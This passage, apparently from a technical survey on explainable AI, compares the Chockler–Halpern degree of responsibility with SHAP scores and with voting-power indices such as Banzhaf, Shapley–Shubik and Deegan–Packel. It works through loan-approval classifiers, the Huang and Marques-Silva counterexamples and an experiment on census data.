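Chockler and Halpern built their measure on the original version of actual causation, in which every cause is a single fact. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) describes the extension to sets of facts as straightforward. In *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (2017), Alechina, Halpern and Logan give the count for the modified version and apply it to teams whose plans have failed. For each cause that includes the fact in question, they add the number of facts in the cause to the number of variables that we must freeze to show that it is a cause. The fact's responsibility is 1/m, where m is the smallest such total.

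If a plan needs n tasks and nobody does any of them, the cause is the whole set of omissions, and each has responsibility 1/n. At 11–0, any six votes form a cause, so each vote again has responsibility 1/6. Suzy's responsibility does change, because the 2004 count doesn't include frozen variables. In the refined model, her throw is a cause by itself, but only with BH frozen at 0, so m = 2 and her responsibility is 1/2.

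In a two-layer classifier, freezing never helps, so a feature value's responsibility is one divided by the size of the smallest minimal change set that contains its feature. With two-valued features, the updated version gives the same number, but the original version may not. In the small-loan example, the original version would assign the missing collateral a responsibility of 1/3, because the contingency that makes it a cause takes two changes.

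Variables with more than two values can also cause problems for the updated version. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* discusses an election that candidate A wins 17–2 over candidate B. If there is also a candidate C who gets no votes, B's two voters are causes of A's victory under both earlier versions. Suppose eight of A's voters switch to C, making the vote 9–2–8. If one of B's voters then switches to C, A only ties. By the 2004 count, that voter has responsibility 1/9 for A's victory, only slightly less than the 1/8 of someone who voted for A. Under the modified version, B's voters have responsibility 0.

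### Blame, and why neither number measures guilt

All of these calculations assume that we know the facts and how the world works. Someone about to act often knows neither. Chockler and Halpern therefore define degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given the agent's uncertainty before acting:

degree of blame = Σ Pr(M, u) × (degree of responsibility in (M, u))

The sum runs over the situations that the agent considers possible, each with its own causal model M and background conditions u.

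One example, credited to Tim Williamson, is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One has live bullets, the others have blanks, and none of them knows who has which. They all fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0. If each marksman considers all ten equally likely to have the live bullets, each has degree of blame 1/10. A marksman who has the live bullets but is certain that he has blanks has responsibility 1 and blame 0.

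The degree of blame depends on whose beliefs are used in the calculation and when they were held. For example, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if calculated from what the doctor believed, but high if calculated from what the doctor should have known. A lawyer for the family would argue for the second calculation.

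Blame in this sense is not moral guilt, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and alternatives. They say that Truman was without question partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging his decision morally would also require looking at what else he could have done and what would have followed. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) later added some of what is missing, including a definition of intention and a utility function that ranks outcomes.

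Billy's 0 shows most clearly that degree of responsibility doesn't measure guilt, since he did the same thing as Suzy and his rock was only slower. Baier and colleagues replace the children with two assassins who shoot the same person, neither knowing about the other, and argue that a court would hold both responsible whichever bullet arrived first. This is a good objection to using degree of responsibility as a moral measure, but it matters little for classifiers, because feature values such as a balance of $2,500 have no intentions to assess.

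### The smallest contingency and all the others

A different objection applies fully to classifiers. Responsibility depends on the size of the smallest contingency, not on how many contingencies there are. In *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021) say that a cause with many minimal contingencies is arguably more influential, because it depends less on any particular other event. They cite this as a motive for work on Shapley-based responsibility.

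Suppose the bank would have approved a loan with a lower balance and either a higher income or a guarantor. The minimal change sets are {balance, income} and {balance, guarantor}, so all three feature values have responsibility 1/2. But approval requires changing the balance, while income and guarantor can substitute for each other. The Shapley value reflects this difference by giving the balance ⅔ and the other two ⅙ each, as in the three-glove game, with the balance as the only left glove. The tie in responsibility doesn't matter to an applicant looking for a short route to approval, since every feature belongs to a route with two changes, but it is a drawback for someone who wants to know which feature mattered most.

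Halpern calls this "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests several alternatives. One replaces 1/(k + 1) with 1/2ᵏ, which makes responsibility fall faster as k grows but does not change any rankings or ties.

Another option is to weight the variables. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a porch collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They give each person responsibility 1/2, and weighting by pounds would change this to 0.9 and 0.1. Both pairs of figures are right only if either load alone would have collapsed the porch. But they set the porch's limit at 999 pounds, so it took both loads to collapse the porch, and each is a but-for cause with responsibility 1, weighted or not.

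Halpern's last suggestion answers the objection by scoring a candidate cause by the share of possible changes to the other variables that would make the outcome depend on it. Suppose one voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3, both can split their votes, and both give them all to Mr. B. The smaller voter has responsibility 1/2, and would still have it with only one vote if the larger voter had a thousand. But only three of the eight possible changes to the larger voter's split make the outcome depend on the smaller voter, so the new score is 3/8. For the loan, this method gives the balance 1 and the other two features 1/3 each. That breaks the tie, but it also gives the balance the same score as a but-for cause, which the balance is not. Halpern did not explore the consequences, and other researchers have since built indices that count all the minimal causes.

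Chockler and Halpern write that a definition like theirs can't be called right or wrong, and should be judged by how useful it is and how well it captures intuitions. In *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, Chockler (2016) goes further and says that the measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility, though some experiments suggest that people also consider how many routes there are. The case for the measure is strongest in engineering, where Chockler and Halpern propose it as a gauge of fault tolerance. If a system needs only one of its three working components to keep running, it can survive the loss of any two, and each component has responsibility 1/3. A component with responsibility 1 can bring the system down by itself. An engineer checking for that danger has good reason to look at the smallest contingency, because a single short route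 to failure is enough.

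## Where do the two measures disagree, and is averaging the reason?

SHAP and degree of responsibility differ in two ways. SHAP uses the model's expected output, whereas responsibility depends on whether a change can alter the output. SHAP also averages over every order of adding the features, whereas responsibility uses only the smallest set of feature changes that works. With a small classifier, we can vary one of these choices while keeping the other fixed and see which one produces a given disagreement.

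Unless stated otherwise, features in the examples below are either 0 or 1, and every combination of values is equally likely. The features are therefore independent, so observational and interventional SHAP give the same scores.

### Good credit in a rejected application

Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick (2021), in *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, describe a bank that approves a loan if the applicant has a credit score above 700 and a balance above $3,000. An applicant with a credit score of 750 and a balance of $2,500 applies, and the bank says no. With yes-or-no features, the rule is

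f = credit ∧ balance

where 1 means approval, and the input is credit = 1, balance = 0.

A higher balance alone would have got the loan approved. With a worse credit score, the loan would have been rejected whether or not the balance was higher. The only minimal change set is {balance}, so the balance has responsibility 1 and the credit score has responsibility 0.

To compute the SHAP scores, we need the expected output at each stage. It is ¼ when we know nothing about the applicant, ½ when we know only that the credit is good, and 0 whenever we know the balance is too low.

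| Order | Credit adds | Balance adds |
|---|---|---|
| Credit, then balance | ½ − ¼ = +¼ | 0 − ½ = −½ |
| Balance, then credit | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − ¼ = −¼ |
| Average | +⅛ | −⅜ |

The scores sum to −¼, which is the actual output of 0 minus the average output of ¼.

The +⅛ is the average of two effects. Learning that the applicant has good credit doubles the chance of approval if the balance is not yet known, and does not change it if the balance is already known. The score is positive because good credit favours approval, even though the application was not approved. Had the balance been high enough, good credit would have been a but-for cause of the approval.

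The but-for test is one component of a SHAP score. Bertossi and colleagues prove that the part of a feature's score that comes from joining last equals the average effect of changing that feature alone, divided by the number of features. This part is −¼ for the balance and 0 for the credit. All of the credit's score comes from the order in which the balance is still unknown when the credit joins.

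Critics call such a score misleading because they judge features by a stricter standard. A minimal sufficient set is a set of features whose present values guarantee the output, but no longer do if any feature is removed from the set. Here {balance} is the only one, since a low balance guarantees rejection whatever the credit. The critics call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set and irrelevant otherwise. They want irrelevant features to score 0 and relevant ones to have nonzero scores.

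This standard picks out the same features as actual causation. As the comparison with Beckers's definition showed, a feature belongs to a minimal change set exactly when it is a necessary element of some set that guarantees the output. The relevant features are therefore those whose values are causes or parts of causes.

### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

A score of ⅛ for an irrelevant feature might be tolerable if the relevant features always scored higher. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva showed that they don't. They started with a computer search, in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, followed it with proofs and a set of small counterexamples. Here are three of them, with degrees of responsibility added:

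| The output is 1 if | Input | Output | Responsibility | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, and x₂ or x₃ is 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | −0.417, −0.042, +0.083 |
| x₃ = 1 and x₂ = 1, or x₃ = 0 and x₁ = 1 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | ½, 1, ½ | +0.125, +0.375, 0 |
| x₄ = 1, and exactly one of x₁, x₂, x₃ is 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | −0.12, −0.12, −0.12, +0.17 |

In the bottom row, changing any one of the first three features changes the output, and changing the fourth never helps. Yet the fourth has the largest score in absolute value, which is how Huang and Marques-Silva rank features. They prove that for every number of features from four upwards, some classifier has an irrelevant feature ranked first.

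The signs of the scores make this case less convincing. The fourth feature plays the same part as the good credit, because the output can be 1 only if x₄ = 1, and here x₄ is 1. Its score is positive and the other three are negative. The output was 0, so someone looking for the features that pushed it towards 0 would pick the right three. Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate an argument from signs and reply that an irrelevant feature is never needed either to keep the output or to change it. That is true of minimal changes, but changing one of the other three features changes the output only if x₄ stays at 1.

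The other two rows are harder to explain away. The top row could describe a bank that requires a steady income and either a guarantor or collateral, and an applicant who has only the collateral. The missing guarantor gets a negative score, as does the missing income. An applicant who relied on the sign would look for a guarantor they don't need, because the collateral already satisfies that part of the rule.

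In the middle row, x₃ decides which of the other two features determines the output. Its SHAP score is 0 because two contributions cancel. Learning x₃ lowers the expected output by ¼ if we know only x₁, and raises it by ¼ if we know only x₂. SHAP gives x₁ a positive score, but x₁ and x₃ both have responsibility ½, because changing them together would change the output and changing either alone would not.

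How often does this happen? The search in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* covered all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four features, each with its 16 possible inputs:

| Problem | Share of functions with at least one such input |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores 0 | 11.90% |
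| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score while a relevant one scores 0 | 3.96% |

These shares overstate how often the problem affects any one applicant, because a function counts even if only one of its 16 inputs shows the problem. The search recorded 105,184 cases of an irrelevant feature outranking a relevant one, among more than a million combinations of function and input, so at most about one input in ten was affected. Most of these functions also look unlike anything a bank would use. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore trained decision trees on six public datasets with yes-or-no features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one on 3% of inputs for one dataset and on 59% for another, with the other four in between. No relevant feature scored 0 in any of the trees.

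### All of them, or any of them

In the loan example, the two measures disagree about which features matter at all. They can also disagree about how much features matter. For example, an AND classifier with ten features outputs 1 only if all ten are 1, and an OR classifier outputs 1 if at least one is. When all ten features are 1, both classifiers output 1.

With AND, changing any one feature changes the output, so each feature has responsibility 1. With OR, the output changes only if all ten features change, so each has responsibility 1/10. The SHAP score of each feature is about 0.1 for AND and about 0.0001 for OR.

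Both measures give the features of the AND classifier more weight, but for different reasons. OR outputs 1 for 1,023 of the 1,024 possible inputs, so its expected output is 0.999 before any feature is known, and SHAP divides only the remaining 1/1,024 among the ten features. AND outputs 1 for a single input, so SHAP divides 1,023/1,024 among its features. The difference in SHAP scores therefore reflects how unusual an output of 1 is for each classifier.

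We can check this by replacing the uniform distribution with one where each feature equals 1 in only 1% of cases. OR now outputs 1 about 10% of the time, and its features score 0.09 each. The AND features still score 0.1 each. The scores are now nearly equal, although the classifiers and the input haven't changed. The degrees of responsibility are still 1/10 for the OR features and 1 for the AND features.

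### A case where responsibility misses something

The classifier A ∨ (B ∧ C), with all three features equal to 1, has the same structure as the earlier loan example, where the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had a lower balance and either a higher income or a guarantor. A = 1 is enough to make the output 1, and so is having both B and C equal to 1. There are again two minimal change sets, {A, B} and {A, C}, so each feature has responsibility ½.

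SHAP gives A more credit than B or C. The expected output is ⅝ before we know any of the inputs, ¾ if we know only B or only C, and 1 once we know A or both B and C. Learning A therefore adds ⅜ if we learn it first, ¼ if we learn it second and nothing if we learn it last, for an average of 5/24. B and C get 2/24 each.

It is hard to deny that A matters more here, since it guarantees the output by itself and B needs C's help. A different version of responsibility reflects this. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) scores each feature as one divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains it. This score is the feature's sufficient responsibility, and the image tool ReX uses an approximate form of it for pixels. The minimal sufficient sets here are {A} and {B, C}, so A gets 1 and B and C each get ½.

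In their own example, a bank approves anyone with a high credit score, anyone with a large balance, and anyone over 20 who wants the loan for education. One applicant qualifies on all three grounds. The credit score and the balance each have a sufficient responsibility of 1, while age and purpose each have ½ because neither is sufficient without the other. To get this applicant rejected, we would have to change the credit score, the balance and either age or purpose, so all four features have an ordinary responsibility of ⅓.

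Sufficient responsibility, like ordinary responsibility, depends only on the size of the smallest set, so it ignores how many sets a feature belongs to. In *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, Létoffé and colleagues construct a case with eight features. Features 1 and 8 together guarantee the output. Feature 2 guarantees it with any two of the remaining five, which makes ten sets of three. Sufficient responsibility gives feature 1 a score of ½ and feature 2 a score of ⅓, although feature 2 belongs to ten times as many of these sets. They think feature 2 should rank higher. Ordinary responsibility gives both features ½.

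### Keeping the average and changing the value function

Huang and Marques-Silva blame Shapley values in the titles of their papers. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* even doubted that anyone could correct the definition and still calculate the scores efficiently. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) instead argues that only the value function is at fault, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) agrees. We can test this by keeping Shapley's average and using a value function other than the expected output.

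One replacement for the average output is the probability that the output stays the same when the features in S keep their values and the rest vary. This helps when the problem comes from treating the output as a quantity. SHAP averages the outputs, so if a bank codes its decisions as 0, 1 and 2, the scores depend on which decision gets which number. The probability of an unchanged output doesn't depend on the coding. But for the rejected loan, it only reverses the signs, giving the balance +⅜ and the credit −⅛, so the irrelevant feature still has a nonzero score.

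The replacement that works is stricter:

v(S) = 1 if the present values of the features in S guarantee the output, and 0 otherwise

In the loan example, a set guarantees rejection exactly when it contains the balance. In every order, the value goes from 0 to 1 when the balance joins, so the balance gets 1 and the credit gets 0, the same as their degrees of responsibility. We changed only the value function, so the expected output caused this disagreement, not averaging.

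The correction also fixes the three counterexamples, where the scores become 1, 0, 0 in the top row; ⅙, ⅔, ⅙ in the middle row; and ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0 in the bottom row. In general, adding features can complete a guarantee but never break one, so no contribution is negative and contributions cannot cancel out. A relevant feature completes a guarantee in at least one order, and an irrelevant feature never does. The corrected Shapley value and the degree of responsibility therefore always agree on which features are causes.

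They can still disagree on the amounts:

| Classifier and input | Responsibility | Sufficient responsibility | SHAP | Corrected Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ∧ balance, at (1, 0) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | +⅛, −⅜ | 0, 1 |
| AND of ten features, all 1 | 1 each | 1/10 each | 0.1 each | 1/10 each |
| OR of ten features, all 1 | 1/10 each | 1 each | 0.0001 each | 1/10 each |
| A ∨ (B ∧ C), at (1, 1, 1) | ½, ½, ½ | 1, ½, ½ | 5/24, 2/24, 2/24 | ⅔, ⅙, ⅙ |

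For A ∨ (B ∧ C), the corrected value keeps SHAP's ranking. The tie between A and the other two must arise because responsibility depends only on the smallest change set. The same is true of the eight-feature case, where the corrected value gives feature 2 a score of 0.36 and feature 1 a score of 0.19, the order that Létoffé and colleagues wanted.

For the AND and OR classifiers, averaging is harmful because it hides whether a feature is necessary or sufficient. Each feature is necessary for the output in the AND classifier and sufficient for it in the OR classifier. The two versions of responsibility reflect this difference, since their values swap between the classifiers, but the corrected Shapley value is 1/10 in both.

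The difference also disappears when sets are valued by what changing them can do, instead of by what they guarantee. Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick use a value function of this kind, in which a set is worth 1 if changing it can alter the output and 0 if it cannot. The voters' Shapley shares were calculated with the same kind of function. For A ∨ (B ∧ C), it produces the three-glove game, with A as the left glove, and the scores are again ⅔, ⅙ and ⅙.

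Létoffé and colleagues prove that the two value functions always give a feature the same Shapley value. A set of features guarantees the output exactly when changing the features outside it cannot alter the output. Suppose features are fixed one at a time in some order, and one of them completes a guarantee. If the features are instead freed one at a time in the reverse order, freeing that same feature first makes it possible to alter the output. The Shapley value gives an order and its reverse equal weight, so the two averages are the same. The proof also covers the Banzhaf index, which gives equal weight to all groups of features instead of all orders.

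Averaging erases the distinction between necessity and sufficiency, whichever of the two we start from. Responsibility preserves it because the smallest change set containing a feature and the smallest sufficient set containing it can have different sizes. We need two numbers per feature to tell a customer both how easily the decision could have gone the other way and how firmly each feature secured it, but the corrected Shapley value provides only one.

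The table leaves out one combination, which is to keep SHAP's expected output and look for the smallest set that works. Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick point out that this makes no sense in general. Their indices need a value that never falls as a set grows. In the loan example, the expected output rises from ¼ to ½ when we add the credit to the set, then drops to 0 when we add the balance, so there is no point at which a set is sufficient.

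### Later corrections

A value of 1 or 0 records only whether a set of features guarantees the output. In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) consider this too coarse, because two sets may both fail to guarantee the output while one leaves far fewer ways to change it. They propose counting the minimal changes that each set rules out.

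Their example has three features, two of which can take three values. The minimal change sets are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. All three features have responsibility ½ and a corrected Shapley value of ⅓. But only one combination of new values for features 1 and 2 changes the output, compared with four for features 1 and 3 and two for features 2 and 3. Fixing a feature rules out every change that involves it. If each pair shares the credit for its changes equally, the scores of features 1, 2 and 3 are in the ratio 5:3:6, so feature 3 ranks highest.

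This method brings back some of SHAP's counting but avoids its problem, because it counts only the inputs that a minimal change can reach instead of every input, so irrelevant features still score 0. It does not restore the difference between AND and OR, since the paper's definition gives each of the ten features 1/10 in both cases.

Bienvenu and colleagues, who are outside this group, have also looked for other uses of the Shapley value. They suggest that their database measures, which like SHAP are derived from it, could address SHAP's theoretical drawbacks.

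In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) ran SHAP and nuSHAP, which estimates corrected scores, on eleven datasets and measured how well the two tools' top five features matched, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers, 0.7 or less for the other tabular datasets, and 0 for images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the results have "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for the iris data but reasonable for the larger datasets. The comparison shows that the choice of value function matters in practice, but it doesn't show which ranking is better unless we already accept the critics' standard of relevance. For complex models, nuSHAP checks its guarantees only against a sample of inputs, so a "guarantee" means that no counterexample turned up in the sample.

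### Does SHAP answer a different question?

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva quote one of several arguments for SHAP, which is that researchers have used it in *Science* and other leading journals and that more than 34,000 works had cited Lundberg and Lee's paper by May 2025. They answer that "rigor cannot be established by popularity", and that scientists should reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. Their point about popularity is fair. Reassessment makes most sense for studies that used the scores to say what individual outputs depended on. The counterexamples are less directly relevant to studies that used the scores to find out which measurements generally move a model's predictions, because that is a different question.

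Another reply is that the value function can be chosen to suit the application. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) takes this view and reports that SHAP's creators came to favour the interventional version because of its causal interpretation. But with independent inputs, the interventional version gives the good credit the same +⅛. Its causal interpretation concerns how fixing an input changes the model's expected output, not whether that input caused this rejection.

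The most serious defence of SHAP is that it was designed to explain the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, not to find causes. If so, the critics are faulting it for failing at a task it wasn't designed for.

This defence works well for the loan. The average applicant has a ¼ chance of approval and this one has none. Good credit raised the chance and the low balance lowered it by more, which is a sensible account. The defence also works for the OR classifier, because almost every input gets a 1 and so there is almost nothing to explain.

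It works less well for a small example in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. The model has two features and outputs a number:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −½ |
| 0 | 1 | 1½ |

The input is (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is ¾, so the gap is ¼. As long as x₁ = 1, the second feature has no effect, and fixing x₁ alone raises the expected output from ¾ to 1, which is the whole gap. Yet SHAP gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of ¼. This is because x₁ adds ¼ when it is fixed first and subtracts ¼ when it is fixed second, since fixing x₂ alone raises the expected output to 1¼. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) shows how to generate any number of classifiers with the same problem, where the only influential feature scores 0 and the others do not. Later work has found continuous models with this problem too.

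SHAP fails here by its own standard as well as by the standards of causation. It is supposed to explain what lifted this output above the average, and the natural answer is x₁. We can defend the scores only as exact answers to a narrower question: how far does learning this feature's value move our expectation, averaged over everything else we might already know? A developer who wants to know which inputs carry information about the model's behaviour may well be interested in that, but a rejected customer has no obvious reason to be.

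Some earlier work made stronger claims for Shapley scores. Huang and Marques-Silva quote a statement that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0. This is true if "influence" means being able to change the expected output for some set of known features. Most readers would take it to mean influence on the particular prediction being explained, and in that sense the statement is false.

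The defence does show a real gap in what the customer can learn from responsibility scores. The good credit has responsibility 0, the same as any feature the model ignores, whereas SHAP gives the credit +⅛ and an ignored feature 0. The good credit shows up only in the balance's responsibility, which would have been ½ instead of 1 if the credit had also been bad, because the applicant would then have needed two changes. A customer told only that credit had responsibility 0 for the rejection might let it go bad, and then a higher balance would no longer be enough for approval.

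## How should many minimal causes be turned into one score per feature?

In the two-condition loan example, the low balance was the only cause of the rejection, so there was nothing to combine. Other applicants may have many minimal change sets, and in the worst case the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of features. An applicant can't use a list that long, and showing only a few sets hides the rest. Biradar and colleagues therefore look for ways to condense the list into one score per feature.

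They start from the change-based value function, which is 1 for any set of features that can alter the output and 0 otherwise, and assume that no feature causally depends on another.

Their example is a bank that approves a loan if the applicant meets any of four rules:

- under 20, and wants the money for education
- over 30, wants it for real estate, and has a credit score above 700
- has a credit score above 700 and more than $300,000 in the bank
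- over 25, and has more than $1,000,000 in the bank

The applicant is 22, wants to buy real estate, and has a credit score of 0 and $50,000 in the bank. No single change would lead to approval, but four pairs of changes would, one for each rule: {age, purpose}, {age, credit}, {credit, balance} and {age, balance}. Age is in three of these sets, credit and balance are in two each, and purpose is in one.

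### Counting the minimal sets

The responsibility index is another name for the degree of responsibility. Every feature here belongs to a pair and none can change the output alone, so all four score ½.

Two other indices come from the study of voting power. The Holler–Packel index counts the minimal change sets that contain the feature. The Deegan–Packel index also adds them up, but a set of two counts for only ½, a set of three for ⅓, and so on. With n features, both totals are divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹, the number of sets that contain any given feature:

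Holler–Packel = (number of minimal change sets containing the feature) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

Deegan–Packel = (sum of 1/size over the same sets) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

Age therefore scores 3/8 = 0.375 on Holler–Packel and (½ + ½ + ½)/8 = 0.188 on Deegan–Packel.

Deegan–Packel takes both the number and the size of the sets into account, but before the division it can score a feature higher when the feature needs others to change the output than when it can do so alone. Biradar and colleagues show this with two models. In the first, feature 1 can change the output alone, so its only minimal change set is {1} and its score is 1. In the second, it can do so only together with another feature. Its sets are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4}, and its score is 3/2.

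The same problem can arise within a single decision. Suppose a bank would have approved an applicant with a guarantor, or with a steady income plus any one of savings, collateral or a longer job history. The applicant has none of these. A guarantor alone would have been enough, but Deegan–Packel ranks income above the guarantor, by 3/2 to 1, because income belongs to three pairs. Holler–Packel does the same, by 3 to 1. Responsibility gives the guarantor 1 and income 1/2.

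### Adding sets with spare members

Biradar and colleagues attribute the flaw to counting only minimal sets. If feature 1 can change the output alone, it can also do so together with feature 2, but {1, 2} isn't minimal, so it isn't counted. They propose counting every set in which the feature is critical, meaning that the set can change the output but couldn't without that feature.

In the four-rule model, {age, purpose, credit} is not minimal, because age and purpose would be enough. But age is critical in it, since changing only purpose and credit would not get the loan approved. Age is critical in five sets: its three pairs, {age, purpose, credit} and {age, purpose, balance}. Three more indices use these sets in different ways:

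- The Banzhaf index counts them and divides by 2ⁿ⁻¹, which gives age 5/8 = 0.625.
- The Johnston index divides each set's point equally among its critical features. Both features are critical in each pair, and only age is critical in the two larger sets, so age gets (3 × ½ + 2 × 1)/8 = 0.438.
- The Shapley–Shubik index is the Shapley value of the change-based game, so it weights each set by the share of orders in which the feature is the one to complete it. With four features, sets of two and three both have weight 1/12, so age gets 5/12 = 0.417.

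All three indices correct the error. If the sets listed above are the only ones in each five-feature model, feature 1 scores 1 on every index when it is decisive alone. When it is decisive only together with other features, it scores 0.875 on Banzhaf, 0.75 on Shapley–Shubik and 0.688 on Johnston. In the guarantor example, the guarantor scores 0.55 on Shapley–Shubik and income scores 0.30.

### Taking two rules away

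Biradar and colleagues then delete the last two rules of the loan model. The applicant is still rejected, but only {age, purpose} and {age, credit} remain as minimal change sets. These are the scores before and after the deletion:

| Index | Age | Purpose | Credit | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0 |
| Holler–Packel | 0.375 → 0.25 | 0.125 → 0.125 | 0.25 → 0.125 | 0.25 → 0 |
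| Deegan–Packel | 0.188 → 0.125 | 0.063 → 0.063 | 0.125 → 0.063 | 0.125 → 0 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.417 → 0.667 | 0.083 → 0.167 | 0.25 → 0.167 | 0.25 → 0 |
| Banzhaf | 0.625 → 0.75 | 0.125 → 0.25 | 0.375 → 0.25 | 0.375 → 0 |
| Johnston | 0.438 → 0.5 | 0.063 → 0.125 | 0.188 → 0.125 | 0.188 → 0 |

For the smaller model, the paper prints Banzhaf and Johnston scores half as large as these. The printed scores match a count that leaves out the sets containing the balance but still divides by 8. On the printed figures, every index except responsibility and Shapley–Shubik lowers the score of age, and Biradar and colleagues suggest that indices like Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel are better for comparing models. By the paper's own definitions, only Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel lower the score of age.

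Age now belongs to fewer minimal change sets, but it isn't obvious that its score should fall. Under the original rules, the applicant could have been approved at 22 with better credit and a larger balance, whereas under the remaining rules every route to approval requires a different age. Someone auditing the bank for age discrimination would want to know that. Shapley–Shubik, Banzhaf and Johnston all reflect it, but responsibility doesn't change, because the shortest route that involves age still takes two changes.

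### What the axioms settle

Biradar and colleagues prove that the responsibility index is the only index that meets five conditions:

- Minimum size monotonicity: a feature's score depends only on the size of its smallest minimal change set, and a smaller set never means a lower score.
- Unit efficiency: a feature scores 1 if its only minimal change set is the feature by itself.
- Symmetry: renaming the features does not affect their scores.
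- Null feature: a feature in no minimal change set scores 0.
- Contraction: if we merge several features, none of them null, the merged feature scores no more than they did in total. It scores exactly that total if together they form the smallest minimal change set for each of them.

These conditions determine the formula. Suppose the only minimal change set has three features. If we merge them, the merged feature can change the output on its own, so it scores 1. By contraction, the three original scores add up to 1, and by symmetry each is ⅓. If there are other minimal change sets, then by minimum size monotonicity a feature's score is the same as if the smallest set containing it were the only one.

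The theorem does not help decide whether the number of sets should matter, because one of its conditions, minimum size monotonicity, already assumes that it should not. The other conditions mainly fix the scale. For example, they exclude Halpern's alternative of 1/2ᵏ, which would give the three features ¼ each, for a total of ¾.

Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel share a different condition, minimal monotonicity. If a feature keeps all its minimal change sets from one model in another, its score in the second model must be at least as high. Minimal monotonicity determines the index when combined with symmetry, the null-feature condition and a rule for what the scores add up to. The index is Deegan–Packel if they add up to the number of minimal change sets divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹, and Holler–Packel if they add up to the sum of the sets' sizes divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. Biradar and colleagues admit that the Holler–Packel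 total is not intuitively obvious and serves mainly to put an upper limit on the scores.

They prove that no index can meet the other three conditions if the scores must always total 1, as they do for the Shapley value of this game. Suppose the only minimal change set is {1, 2}. Features 1 and 2 must then get ½ each. Now suppose another model has two minimal change sets, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Features 1 and 2 belong to the same sets as before, so they still get ½ each. By the same reasoning, features 3 and 4 get ½ each, so the total is 2.

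Shapley–Shubik scores add up to 1 but violate minimal monotonicity. In the second model, all four features get ¼, so features 1 and 2 lose half their score because of a set that contains neither of them. Dividing the Deegan–Packel sum by the number of minimal change sets, instead of by 2ⁿ⁻¹, has the same effect. The two properties conflict only when we compare scores across models or cases. Létoffé and colleagues use a version of minimal monotonicity that compares two features in the same case, and both Shapley–Shubik and the rescaled Deegan–Packel satisfy it while adding up to 1.

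Huang and colleagues prove that, apart from scale, Deegan–Packel is also the Shapley value of a simplified version of the game behind their own score. In the simplified game, the value of a set of fixed features is the number of minimal change sets it blocks. Bienvenu and colleagues prove a similar result for database queries, showing that any measure that adds up weights for the minimal sets of facts supporting an answer is the Shapley value of some game. Users can choose weights that favour small sets or facts that appear in many sets.

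Any list of scores is the Shapley value of a game in which each group is worth the sum of its members' scores, so it is not remarkable in itself that the Deegan–Packel scores are a Shapley value. The result is interesting because its game has a natural meaning. It also shows that the same scores can come from both counting causes and calculating a Shapley value.

### The six indices on census data

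Biradar and colleagues tested how much the choice of index matters in practice using Adult-Income, a census dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a decision tree of depth 5 on roughly 30,000 people, and the tree was about 84% accurate on the test data. They computed all six indices exactly for 1,000 randomly chosen people. To check whether a set of features could change the output, they tried a few hand-picked values for each feature, such as ages of 20, 30 and 85.

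A cosine similarity of 1 means that two indices give proportional scores. The average cosine similarity between responsibility and each of the other indices was 0.992 for Deegan–Packel, 0.983 for Banzhaf, 0.959 for Shapley–Shubik, 0.949 for Johnston and 0.927 for Holler–Packel. Shapley–Shubik and Johnston had a similarity of 0.999. The least similar pair was Holler–Packel and Johnston, at 0.785.

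These numbers overstate how alike the indices are, because no score is negative and features that are not causes score 0 on every index. In the original four-rule loan model, for example, responsibility gives all four features the same score and Shapley–Shubik gives age five times the score of purpose, yet the cosine similarity between the two indices is 0.90.

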